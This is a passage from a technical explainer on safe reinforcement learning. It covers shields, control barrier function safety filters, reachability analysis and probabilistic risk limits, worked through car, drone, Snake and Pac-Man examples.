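Pranger and Könighofer found the same pattern in 2026. In one of their grids, an agent had to reach a goal without getting caught by an adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, while the agent with an absolute shield quickly learned to reach the goal. The shield helped even though it was stricter than necessary. It guarded against any move the adversary might make, but the adversary followed a fixed patrol route. On the slippery tiles beside the lava, one agent had a shield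 that allowed a risk of 1%, and another had a shield that allowed 0.1%. Both agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times.

The more lasting contribution is the software, TempestPy, which reduces shielding to three steps in Python. One command writes the model of the grid, a second computes the risk of every action in every state, and a third wraps the environment so the agent can choose only allowed actions. Users who write their own model also have to supply a function that maps each observation to a state in that model.

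Anyone who uses TempestPy for absolute safety should check that at least one action in the starting state has a risk of zero. Otherwise, the state is outside the safe set. If no action meets the risk limit, the software returns the least risky actions instead of an empty list, so the agent continues without any warning that safety is no longer guaranteed.

If the rule depends on past events, as the valve rule does, the actions it allows at a given water level can change over time. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore give the learner the shield's state as well as the environment's. Any algorithm that provably converges on an ordinary MDP then also converges with the shield in place, as long as the shield's method for choosing replacement actions stays fixed.

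### The cost of the computation

A simple version of the backward algorithm scans every state in every round. A faster version keeps a count of the actions that are still safe in each state. When it marks a state, it looks only at the transitions that lead there, crosses off the actions that those transitions make unsafe, and marks any state whose count reaches zero. It therefore processes each transition only once. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the running time as O(m) for a game with m transitions, so doubling the number of transitions roughly doubles the time.

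Every extra variable multiplies the number of states, as the dots did in Pac-Man. Ten variables that take ten values each give ten billion states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. TempestPy is limited to small models because it stores every state individually, but Pranger and Könighofer plan to add methods that avoid this.

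Safety rules that depend on earlier states make the problem worse. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) studied limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for models that record only position. A speed limit concerns two successive positions, an acceleration limit three and a jerk limit four. The obvious approach treats each such sequence as one state, so a jerk limit on a road with 100 positions needs 100⁴ states, or a hundred million.

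Cano and colleagues show that the shield can store one position fewer, because the candidate next position completes the sequence. This reduces the number to a million. They also prove that storing even less is not enough in general. When there are limits at several levels, they save more work by solving the speed limit first and discarding every sequence that cannot respect it before considering acceleration. Both ideas substantially reduced the computation in their experiments.

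The finished shield can also take up a lot of memory, because it is a table that lists the allowed actions for each state separately. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), another tool for computing shields, saves memory by storing the shield as a decision tree. Neighbouring states often allow the same actions, so a few tests on the state can replace a large part of the table.

### Computing the shield while the agent runs

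Most agents visit only a small fraction of the states in their model. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes the shield during operation, and only for the decisions that come up. In its example, a service robot moving through a building's corridors has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, which leaves time to compute the shield.

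When the robot enters a corridor, the program works out where the other moving agents might be when the robot reaches the crossing. It builds a small model that covers those possibilities and a fixed number of further steps, called the horizon. For each corridor the robot could take next, the program computes the lowest achievable probability of an accident within the horizon. It blocks the corridors that are much riskier than the safest one. If another agent makes a decision in the meantime, the program can update the result.

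The researchers tested this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake through a maze to collect apples. A full table of states would be enormous, because a snake's body can bend differently at every crossing. They timed 200 computations at each setting:

- With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second.
- With a horizon of 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three.
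- With a horizon close to 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest took minutes.

The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly at all with the length of the snake. The method saves time by skipping decisions that never arise. It doesn't speed up individual computations, which already took less than a tenth of a second each for the Pac-Man shield.

With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learner had no collisions during training. It won 96 of 100 test games with the shield still on, while a learner that had never had a shield won 54.

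A second experiment tested the effect of removing the shield after training. A more powerful learner, rewarded for cutting off its opponent, played 1,000 games under each condition. With no shield during play, the version trained without a shield won 870 games, while the version trained with one won only 698. With the shield on, they won almost equally often, at 913 and 906 games. Könighofer and colleagues tried to teach the shielded learner about danger by heavily penalizing every action the shield blocked, but that raised its unshielded wins to 776 at most. A shielded agent has little experience of danger, which is one more reason to keep the shield on after training.

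Online shielding no longer proves that the agent will always have a safe action. A state can look safe for the next 15 steps even though the environment can force an accident on the 16th. The program always allows the least risky action, so the agent can always act, but in a bad position that action may still be very dangerous. The researchers recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points.

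Computation time also has no upper limit, so the agent can reach a decision before the shield is ready. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting. That alternative must also be safe. A robot in an empty corridor can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

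## Continuous systems and the limits of the actuators

The marking algorithm works through a finite list of states, but a car's position and speed can take any value, so engineers describe its safe set with a formula instead of a table. They build a safety filter, which does the job of a post-shield but changes a continuous command, such as the braking force, as little as safety allows. The size of the safe set depends on the actuators, which are the brakes and motors that carry out the commands.

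### A car and a wall

A car is 50 m from a wall and heading straight for it at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops after v²/(2a) metres.

- If the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 m. It can stop with 10 m to spare.
- If they can deliver only 3 m/s², it needs 400/6 = 66.7 m. No command prevents the crash, and even with the brakes fully on from this moment, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

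The safety rule, position and speed are the same in both cases, but with the weaker brakes the car is already in a dead end.

Control theorists call a set of states control invariant if some controller that respects the actuator limits can keep the system inside it forever. The largest such set that contains no unsafe states is called the viability kernel, and it is the same as the safe set W. For a car moving towards the wall, it contains every state in which the distance d is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2a). From 50 m away, the highest safe speed is therefore 22.4 m/s with the stronger brakes and 17.3 m/s with the weaker ones.

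### The barrier function and its program

The formula for the safe set also gives a way to enforce it. Define

h = d − v²/(2a).

This is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. The car is in the safe set as long as h is not negative. If u is the current braking rate, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate u, so h changes at the rate

ḣ = −v + vu/a = v(u/a − 1).

Full braking (u = a) keeps h constant, and anything less reduces it.

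To keep h from becoming negative, it would be enough to stop it from falling once it reaches zero. But that rule would act only at the exact edge of the safe set, and a controller that works in time steps could jump across the edge before the rule applied. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* therefore recommends a condition that applies everywhere in the set:

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 1, h may fall by at most 10 metres per second when it is 10 m, and by at most 1 metre per second when it is 1 m. It can approach zero but never pass it. A function used in this way is called a barrier function.

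For the car, the condition becomes u ≥ a(1 − αh/v). With a = 5, h is 10 m, so for α = 1 the car has to brake at 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s² or more.

The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the one the agent chose. It solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance:

minimise (u − u_agent)², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh and the limits of the brakes.

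The filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the agent chooses to coast, and changes nothing if the agent brakes at 4 m/s². With several commands, such as braking and steering, the program minimises the sum of the squared changes. The nearest permitted command can also leave a robot standing in front of an obstacle, which is a problem for the task but not for safety.

The value of α determines how early the filter acts. In the same state, α = 0.5 requires 3.75 m/s² of braking, while α = 2 requires none yet. A small α makes the filter brake early and gently. A very large α approximates the Simplex approach, which leaves the controller alone until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that kind of switching can wear out actuators and feel abrupt to passengers. The filter responds more smoothly, but it needs derivatives and usually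 more computation.

If the brakes can deliver the rate a that appears in h, the program has a solution in every state of the safe set. The required braking is a(1 − αh/v), which never exceeds a while h is at least zero. The filter keeps h at or above zero, so a solution exists at every later moment too.

With a simpler barrier, the program may have no solution even when the car can still stop in time. Suppose the designer sets h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the braking command, so the program has nothing to adjust. The standard remedy is a high-order barrier function, which turns the distance rule into a speed rule, such as v ≤ 0.4d, and then applies the barrier condition to that. At 50 m this permits exactly 20 m/s. But to stay within this limit as the distance shrinks, the car would have to brake at 0.4 × 20 = 8 m/s². Its brakes deliver only 5 m/s², so the program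 has no solution, even though the car could stop in 40 m.

### A solution now is not a solution later

The opposite error, overestimating the brakes, is more dangerous. Suppose the designer assumes 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s². The car then needs 66.7 m to stop and has only 50 m. The filter still computes h = 10 m and, at α = 1, requires braking of 2.5 m/s². The brakes can supply that, so the program has a solution and gives no sign of the error.

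The table shows what happens at 50 m and 20 m/s for each combination of assumed and actual brakes.

| Braking assumed in h | Braking available | h | Braking required (α = 1) | Solution now? | Can the car stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² | Yes | No |
| 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | −16.7 m | 5.5 m/s² | No | No |
| 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | −16.7 m | 5.5 m/s² | No | Yes |

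In the second row, the program stops having a solution about a quarter of a second later, when the required braking exceeds 3 m/s². By then the car is 45 m from the wall and needs 62 m to stop. Running the filter earlier would not have helped. For a car approaching at a steady 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking until the wall is 60 m away, but the weaker brakes must be fully on by 66.7 m to stop the car in time.

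Engineers call the program pointwise feasible if it has a solution at this step, and persistently feasible if it has one at this step and every later one. Only persistent feasibility keeps the car safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives two conditions that together ensure it. Obeying the constraint must keep the system inside some set of acceptable states, and in every state in that set, the actuators must be able to deliver a command that obeys it. The mistaken design meets the first condition but not the second, because at h = 0 the constraint requires braking at 5 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver.

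Test drives may not reveal the mistake. With α = 0.2, the filter starts to slow a car travelling at 20 m/s when the wall is still 140 m away. It never requires more than about 2.2 m/s², so the car stops safely even on the weaker brakes. At 40 m/s, the same filter eventually requires more than 3 m/s², and no available command satisfies it. A builder should therefore calculate the required command at the edge of the safe set, over the full range of speeds, and compare it with the weakest braking the car will ever have. As the last row of the table shows, a filter that assumes weak brakes when the real ones are strong rejects states from which the car could have stopped.

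### An exact test for one constraint

Many machines have several actuators that can contribute to safety. In Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, the barrier condition takes the form

c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ ≥ r,

where uᵢ is the command to actuator i, cᵢ is the effect of that command on ḣ, and r is the total effect required. Each command has a lower and an upper limit. The most that the actuators can achieve together is

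M = the sum over i of max(cᵢuᵢ,min, cᵢuᵢ,max),

which comes from setting every actuator to whichever of its limits helps more. The program has a solution exactly when r ≤ M.

For the car with the wrong h, c is v/a = 4 and r is v − αh = 10. Brakes that deliver 3 m/s² give M = 12, so the car passes the test even though the crash is already unavoidable. The test is exact only for the present step, as Autenrieb and colleagues state.

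The same test applies to actuators that cannot change instantly. Suppose the braking rate can rise by at most 10 m/s² per second and the controller runs every tenth of a second. A coasting car can then reach only 1 m/s² in the next step, so M falls to 4 and the test fails. Here h is also wrong, because the brakes take half a second to reach 5 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance from 40 m to about 45 m. The designer has to add the current braking rate to the state.

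If a solution exists and the agent's command is within the actuator limits, Autenrieb and colleagues' procedure finds a solution in at most n passes for n actuators. It spreads the required correction over all the actuators, fixes any that reach a limit at that limit, and redistributes the rest among the others. Suppose a filter needs a total braking effect of 7, and the front brakes can supply at most 3 and the rear brakes at most 5. An equal split would be 3.5 each, so the procedure fixes the front brakes at 3 and the rear brakes supply 4. A filter that ignored the limits when splitting the correction, then reduced the front brakes to 3, would get only 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 and break the constraint even though a solution existed.

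A general-purpose solver may stop because no solution exists or because its numerical method did not converge, and these failures require different responses. The new procedure checks whether its answer holds despite rounding errors, then reports a verified command, a verified finding that no solution exists, or an unresolved case. It limits the number of calculation steps, though the time they take still depends on the hardware.

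### Several constraints at once

Constraints that are easy to meet separately can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the wall, but a lorry is so close behind that braking at more than 2 m/s² is unsafe. No braking rate satisfies both constraints, however strong the brakes are.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for the program to have a solution when a system's motion and safety limits are described by linear equations. It groups the constraints that act on the same combination of commands. Each constraint sets a lower or an upper limit on that combination, and the actuators add further limits. If the actuators can set each combination independently, the program has a solution exactly when, in every group, the highest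 lower limit is no greater than the lowest upper limit.

Before the system runs, a designer can also use linear programming, a standard and efficient optimisation method, to check whether a solution exists in every state of a chosen region. Mousavi and colleagues prove that if one does, and a few further technical conditions hold, the filter keeps the system in that region, so the program always has a solution.

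The first example is a system with a position x, a velocity v and a command that sets the acceleration, which must stay between −2 and 2. It has five safety limits, one of which is x + v + 1 ≥ 0. The original design allowed the state x = 2, v = −2.8. In that state, the barrier for this safety limit has the value 0.2 and the command has to be at least 2.6, which is more than the actuator can deliver. The state satisfied all five safety limits, so checking those alone would have missed the problem.

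The researchers fixed this by changing the gains, which play the role of α. A limit on position needs two gains because the command affects position only through velocity. The earlier gain shapes the region where the filter keeps the system, and the final gain determines how fast the system may approach the region's edge. The researchers halved the earlier gain for both position limits, which removed the problem states from the region. They then proved that a shared final gain of at least 7/19 (about 0.37) guarantees a solution everywhere in the smaller region, and they used 0.4.

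Raising the final gain loosens a constraint only where the system is still some distance from the edge of the region. At the edge, the gain multiplies zero, so no value of the gain can resolve a conflict there. The designer has to change the region, relax a safety limit or fit stronger actuators instead. The method identifies such conflicts in advance, which avoids much pointless tuning.

In a second example, a simulated aircraft had limits on roll rate, sideways slip and sideways load, but only two control surfaces to enforce all three. A filter for roll rate and slip alone let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter for all three kept the load to 0.00771 g. The second filter passed this test, but the test doesn't prove that it would always work, because the simulation was more realistic than the linear model the filter was based on. A builder would still need to show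 that the model is close enough to the real aircraft.

### Why a slack variable does not restore the guarantee

Software that stops because a program has no solution is awkward, so engineers often add a slack variable s ≥ 0. They replace the barrier condition with

ḣ ≥ −αh − s

and add a large penalty for s to the quantity being minimised. (This s is separate from the slack in a constrained MDP's cost budget.) The program now always has a solution as long as the actuators have some permitted command, because s can make up for whatever they cannot deliver.

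The guarantee depended on ḣ being at least zero when h reaches zero, and a positive s allows ḣ to be negative there. For the car whose braking is assumed to be 5 m/s² but is actually 3 m/s², the original condition requires 5 m/s² at h = 0 and a speed of 10 m/s. With slack, the program can return 3 m/s² and s = 4, so h falls at 4 m/s. The program has a solution, but the car is leaving even the set that was wrongly calculated to be safe.

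A poorly chosen penalty can also weaken the filter when the original program has a solution. At 50 m, the condition for the car is 4u + s ≥ 10. If the agent coasts and the program minimises u² + s², it returns braking of about 2.35 m/s² instead of 2.5, because a little slack adds less to the objective than the extra braking would. A weight of 100 on s² brings the braking very close to 2.5, but still slightly below it.

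Slack is still useful as a warning. A builder can record every step where s is positive and treat it as having no guarantee. But s = 0 does not prove safety. At 50 m, the car with the weak brakes can satisfy the original condition without slack.

### Computing the safe set by reachability

The surest way to avoid these failures is to derive h from the actuator limits. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this for continuous systems, much as the marking algorithm does for finite ones. For each state, it computes a value V, the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it uses the best possible commands from then on. If V is negative, a violation is unavoidable. If there are disturbances, the calculation assumes the worst ones within a stated range.

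For the car, the best command is full braking, and the smallest margin is the distance left when the car stops. V is therefore d − v²/(2a), the same function as h. Most machines have no such short formula, so a computer has to find V by solving a differential equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each variable, a robot with six variables needs 10¹² points.

The calculation also depends on where the obstacles are. Derajić (2026) notes in the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that it takes too much computation to repeat whenever a robot encounters new surroundings. Derajić instead trains neural networks on solutions computed in advance, so that a robot can estimate V approximately as it moves. In simulations and experiments with ground and aerial robots, robots using these networks avoided collisions better than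 those using methods based on distance alone.

The networks learn only the amount to subtract from the distance, and this amount can't be negative. A position inside an obstacle that the robot has detected therefore never counts as safe, however poor the network is. But a network can still subtract too little. For the car at 20 m/s, the right amount is 40 m, so a network that subtracts 30 m would count the car as safe at 35 m from the wall, where it can no longer stop. Most of the work used a grid solver to produce the training data, which limited it to models with few variables. Searching over sequences of extreme commands instead extended it to systems with up to 13 variables. The results are candidate barrier functions, which someone still has to verify.

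### Keeping a plan that ends somewhere safe

A predictive filter avoids computing the whole safe set. At each step, it simulates the agent's command and searches for a plan that takes the system from the resulting state to a region where it can remain safe indefinitely. For the car, that region is any position in front of the wall at zero speed. If the filter finds a plan, it carries out the agent's command and stores the plan. If it doesn't, it follows the plan it stored at the previous step.

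The guarantee lasts because the filter stores its plan. If the filter carries out the first command of a valid plan and then finds no new one, the remaining commands still lead to the safe region, so it always has a plan to follow. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that the planner can therefore be unreliable, and may even be a neural network, as long as a separate check confirms each plan before the filter relies on it.

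Without the final region, the filter could miss accidents just beyond its horizon, as the online shield can. From 20 m/s, the car needs four seconds of full braking to stop, so a filter that plans only two seconds ahead would either reject safe states or need a larger final region, such as all speeds from which the car can still stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but its final region can be a circle that it can keep flying. For a spacecraft near another one, the region can be an orbit that stays clear of the other spacecraft without thrust. These regions are safe only while the model holds, and an aircraft can't keep circling after its fuel runs out.

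The main drawback is the computation required while the machine is running, because the filter has to simulate or optimise a whole trajectory at every step. It can also fail to find a plan when one exists. Predictions become less accurate as they get longer. A designer can shorten them by computing a larger final region in advance, but that brings back some of the work the method was meant to avoid. If the system is uncertain, every stored plan must work for all the disturbances in the model, or it may fail when the filter has to use it.

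### Building a barrier from a backup manoeuvre

A designer who already has a reliable backup manoeuvre can find safe states by simulating it, without searching for a plan. A state is safe if the simulated manoeuvre starting there breaks no rule and ends in a safe region. Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from hitting the ground, works this way, comparing its predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

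Auto GCAS switches to its manoeuvre all at once, but a barrier built from the manoeuvre can intervene more gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a filter that simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and calculates how a small change in the present command would move each point on the simulated path. The filter then solves a quadratic program with a barrier condition for each of these points and another that keeps the end of the path in the safe region.

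This makes the program larger. One example in the tutorial simulates a spacecraft's manoeuvre for 3 seconds at intervals of 0.05 seconds, which gives 61 points. The backup controller also has to be smooth enough for the derivatives to exist. The system could still break a rule between two points unless the designer adds a margin.

As with the recovery region in a Simplex design, the choice of backup manoeuvre determines how much of the safe set the agent can use. If a car can brake at 5 m/s² but its backup manoeuvre brakes at only 3 m/s², the filter treats travelling at 20 m/s when 50 m from an obstacle as unsafe, even though full braking would stop the car in time. Accepting that loss is usually worthwhile for a machine with too many variables for reachability analysis, provided someone has tested the manoeuvre on the real machine.

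### Training with the filter and deploying without it

All these filters have to keep running after training, which can be difficult on a walking robot with limited computing power and noisy sensors. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a policy that would not need a filter afterward. During training, the policy proposes a velocity, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition, and the simulated robot carries out the filtered velocity. The policy loses reward when its proposal breaks the condition, and loses more the further the proposal is from the filtered velocity.

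The researchers tested this in a simulated two-dimensional world, where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Each figure is the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the agent succeeded.

| Method used in training | With the filter in the test | Without the filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
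| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. The *Snake* experiment showed the same pattern.

Most of the benefit at deployment seems to have come from the safety reward. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with the filter probably made the policy more robust. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up learning.

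The method also worked on a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. Without a filter, the robot steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led it into them, and it climbed 0.3 m steps that a policy trained without the method could not climb. These demonstrations do not provide a failure rate for a robot working near people.

Without the filter, there is no formal guarantee of safety. Yang and colleagues prove that a controller that always satisfies the barrier condition stays safe when it runs in small time steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. This covers the filter during training, but it doesn't show that the trained network satisfies the condition in every state, or even in most. The proof also assumes that the robot can set its velocity directly and without limit, which would mean the car could stop instantly in front of the wall.

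A builder who can run a filter should therefore keep it. In the simulated world, removing it raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7% even for the best policy. Training with both the filter and the safety reward is still worthwhile because it gives the policy some protection if the filter fails. Without a filter, the case for safety has to rest on testing, with enough tests for the level of risk. Even if a policy completed 1,000 layouts without failing, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%.

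## Setting a limit on risk when absolute safety is impossible

Suppose a drone's motors have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any second of flight. The backward algorithm ignores how unlikely this is, so it marks every state in which the drone is airborne, and the resulting shield never lets the drone take off.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses how to model sensors and actuators that rarely fail. Assuming they never fail is too optimistic, but assuming they may fail at any moment is too pessimistic to be useful. The alternative is to assign a probability to each failure and limit the chance of an accident.

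### Small risks over a long time

A limit on risk needs a period of time to apply to. If every step carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one accident in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step carries a 0.1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63% after 1,000 steps and more than 99% after 5,000. If the agent runs forever and the risk per step never falls, an accident is certain eventually, so a 5% limit on the chance of an accident over unlimited time is as impossible to meet as a limit of zero.

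The usual remedy is to count only accidents within a fixed horizon. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. A limit on risk over an infinite horizon still makes sense if the agent can reach a state where the risk stops, as a drone does when it lands for good.

### The minimal violation probability

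To judge an action, the shield needs to know how dangerous the situation would be afterwards if the agent then behaved as safely as possible. Let m(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. This is the minimal violation probability, and three rules define it:

- If s is unsafe, m(s, h) = 1.
- If s is not unsafe and no steps remain, m(s, 0) = 0.
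- Otherwise, m(s, h) = the minimum over all actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′, h − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The sum in the last rule is the risk of action a. A program computes the values for one step, uses them to compute the values for two steps, and so on. The work grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

The wind has a 5% chance of diverting each of the drone's moves. In cell 4A, going east hits a building whether or not the wind blows, so its risk is 100%. Going north hits one only if the wind blows, so m(4A, 1) = 5%. If the drone goes east from 3A with two steps left, it reaches 4A with probability 95% and 4B with probability 5%. The risk of that move is 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%, plus 5% of the one-step risk in 4B.

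Over unlimited time, m(s) no longer depends on h, so the last rule becomes an equation with m on both sides. This equation can have several solutions. Setting m to 1 everywhere always solves it, because an average of ones is one. The true probabilities are the smallest solution.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard method for computing this risk, value iteration, can underestimate it. The method repeats an update until the numbers settle, and it approaches the true risk from below. Suppose an agent is stuck on a ledge with a 1% risk of falling at every step. After ten rounds, value iteration gives a risk of 9.6%, but the agent is certain to fall eventually. A shield that guarantees a limit on risk needs an estimate that is never too low, and newer versions of value iteration, such as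 interval iteration, provide one.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

The simplest probabilistic shield allows an action only if its risk is at most an absolute threshold, such as 10%. In a bad enough state, every action's risk exceeds the threshold, so the shield blocks them all.

Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold in their Pac-Man shield for this reason. They choose a number δ between 0 and 1 and allow action a in state s if

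δ × (risk of a) ≤ risk of the safest action in s.

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1, any action up to twice as risky as the safest one when δ = 0.5, and every action when δ = 0. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has at least one action available.

The two thresholds can give very different answers:

| Risks of the available actions | Allowed by an absolute limit of 10% | Allowed by a relative limit with δ = 0.5 |
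|---|---|---|
| 2%, 3%, 8% | All three | 2% and 3% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | None | 20% and 30% |
| 0%, 0.1%, 5% | All three | 0% only |

The relative threshold is strictest where the agent has a risk-free option and most lenient where every option is dangerous. In the second row, it lets the agent take a 30% risk although a 20% option was available. In the third row, it blocks a risk of one in a thousand. A builder who wants to tolerate small risks in safe places could use an additive threshold, which allows a fixed number of percentage points above the risk of the safest action.

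Since the shield stores the risks in a table, an engineer can change δ without recomputing anything. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and tightening it again once progress resumes. That may be reasonable in a game, but if an agent is stuck because the only way forward is dangerous, this rule would allow it to go that way.

### Three limits for a drone in the wind

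*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how the choice of limit affects the task. In each cell, wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone, in a direction that varied by cell. The shields used absolute thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% with a horizon of 20 steps.

| Limit | Route the drone learned |
|---|---|
| No shield | The shortest and narrowest route between the buildings |
| 5% or 3% | Between the buildings, but slightly further from the walls |
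| 0 | All the way round the building, the longest route |

Stricter limits led to fewer collisions during training. The zero limit also lowered the final reward because of the detour. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and received more reward than with no shield or the zero limit.

Absolute safety was possible in this grid, but the risk-free route was much longer than the direct one. Accepting a small risk removed most of the extra distance. This benefit depends on the map, and if the detour had been only one cell longer than the direct route, accepting risk would have made little difference. A builder can compute shields for several risk limits and compare the resulting routes before choosing a limit.

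The shield applies the 3% limit again at every step, so 3% is also not the probability that the drone crashes on its way to the target.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the problem with a small example; the numbers here are ours. An agent takes four steps. At each step it chooses either action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes an accident 6% of the time. The total risk of an accident must not exceed 10%.

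At the first step, the shield calculates that B followed by three As has a risk of 6%, so it allows B. If nothing goes wrong, the agent faces the same choice at the second step. B followed by As still has a risk of 6% from there, so the shield allows B again. Although each decision meets the 10% limit, an agent that uses B twice has a total risk of 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%, and one that uses it four times has a total risk of 21.9%.

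The article describes three ways to design the shield:

- It can allow B every time, as above.
- It can allow B only if the agent has not used it before.
- It can never allow B.

The paper allows B every time. It rejects the once-only rule because that rule is hard to compute in general and counts past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong. Forbidding B works in this example, but in other problems the same rule can block every action even though safe policies exist.

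The purpose of the limit determines whether it should count risks the agent has already survived. For a single drone already in the air, only future risks matter. But an operator who promises in advance that at most 10% of flights will end in an accident has to count every risk. If 1,000 drones each used B four times, about 219 would crash.

A crude way to keep the promise is to divide the limit by the number of steps. If no action is more than 2.5 percentage points riskier than the safest one available, four steps can add at most 10 points. This rule would forbid B altogether, even though using it once stays within the limit. For a mission of 1,000 steps, it would allow only 0.01 percentage points of extra risk per step.

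The relative threshold doesn't limit the total risk either. Suppose the limit is 10%, the safest first action has a risk of 10%, and another has a risk of 20%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the riskier action, which exceeds the limit by itself. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a case exists for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. It also proves that the same kind of shield can block actions in a model where no policy could exceed the limit.

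### No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

An absolute shield guarantees safety and never changes a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both when the limit on risk is between 0 and 1. Their proof needs only a very small model.

Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to a left room or a right room. Each room has one harmless action and one that is certain to cause an accident. The limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms, whether left or right, has a risk of exactly 50%, so it is safe. A policy that takes it in both rooms has a risk of 100%, which exceeds the limit.

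Now suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the dangerous action.

- If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the agent that would have been careful on the right, whose policy was safe.
- If the shield allows it, the shield must block the dangerous action in the right room, or the total could reach 100%. It then interferes with the agent that takes a risk only on the right, whose policy was also safe.

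The shield monitors what the agent does in the room it entered, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the other room. This problem doesn't arise with a risk limit of zero, because the dangerous action in either room breaks the rule whatever the agent would do in the other.

The example extends to other limits. For a limit of 10%, we can add a first step that ends the run harmlessly 80% of the time and otherwise leads to the coin toss. One dangerous room then contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% to the total risk.

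The theorem applies to a shield that has access only to the history and the agent's current proposal. If an engineer has a finished policy and can query it in every state, a model checker can compute the policy's total risk directly and reject it if the risk is too high. This check doesn't help during training, when the policy keeps changing.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since a shield can't provide both guarantees, Heck and colleagues design shields that keep one and weaken the other. The designs rest on different assumptions about the paths the agent didn't take.

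**The optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would have been as careful as possible everywhere else.** It keeps a running total called the incurred risk. At each step, it adds

(probability of getting this far along this path) × (risk of the chosen action − risk of the safest action).

The total may not exceed the limit minus the minimal violation probability at the start. In the four-step example, the first B adds 6%. The second would add 0.94 × 6% = 5.6%, bringing the total to 11.6%, so the shield blocks it. In the two rooms, however, the dangerous action adds 0.5 × 100% = 50% on either side. The shield allows it in both, and the total risk can reach 100%. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the behavior observed so far is consistent with some safe policy.

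**The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent takes as much risk as possible everywhere else.** It allows a risky action only if the total risk would still stay within the limit under that assumption. In the four-step example, it blocks B until the last step, because after two As the agent could still use B twice and reach 11.6%, but after three As it can use B only once. In the two rooms, it always blocks the dangerous action. The shield guarantees that the total risk stays within the limit, but it also blocks many safe policies.

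Both calculations also work for an agent that chooses at random. The shield then uses the probabilities the agent assigned to its actions, because an agent that tossed a coin between A and B took some risk even if the toss came up A.

**A saturated shield guarantees the limit, but would lose that guarantee if it allowed any more policies.** In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the dangerous action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Others split the risk by allowing the action with probability 30% on the left and 70% on the right, or any other pair that adds up to 100%. None of these shields is better than the others in general, so somebody has to choose how to divide the risk between the rooms.

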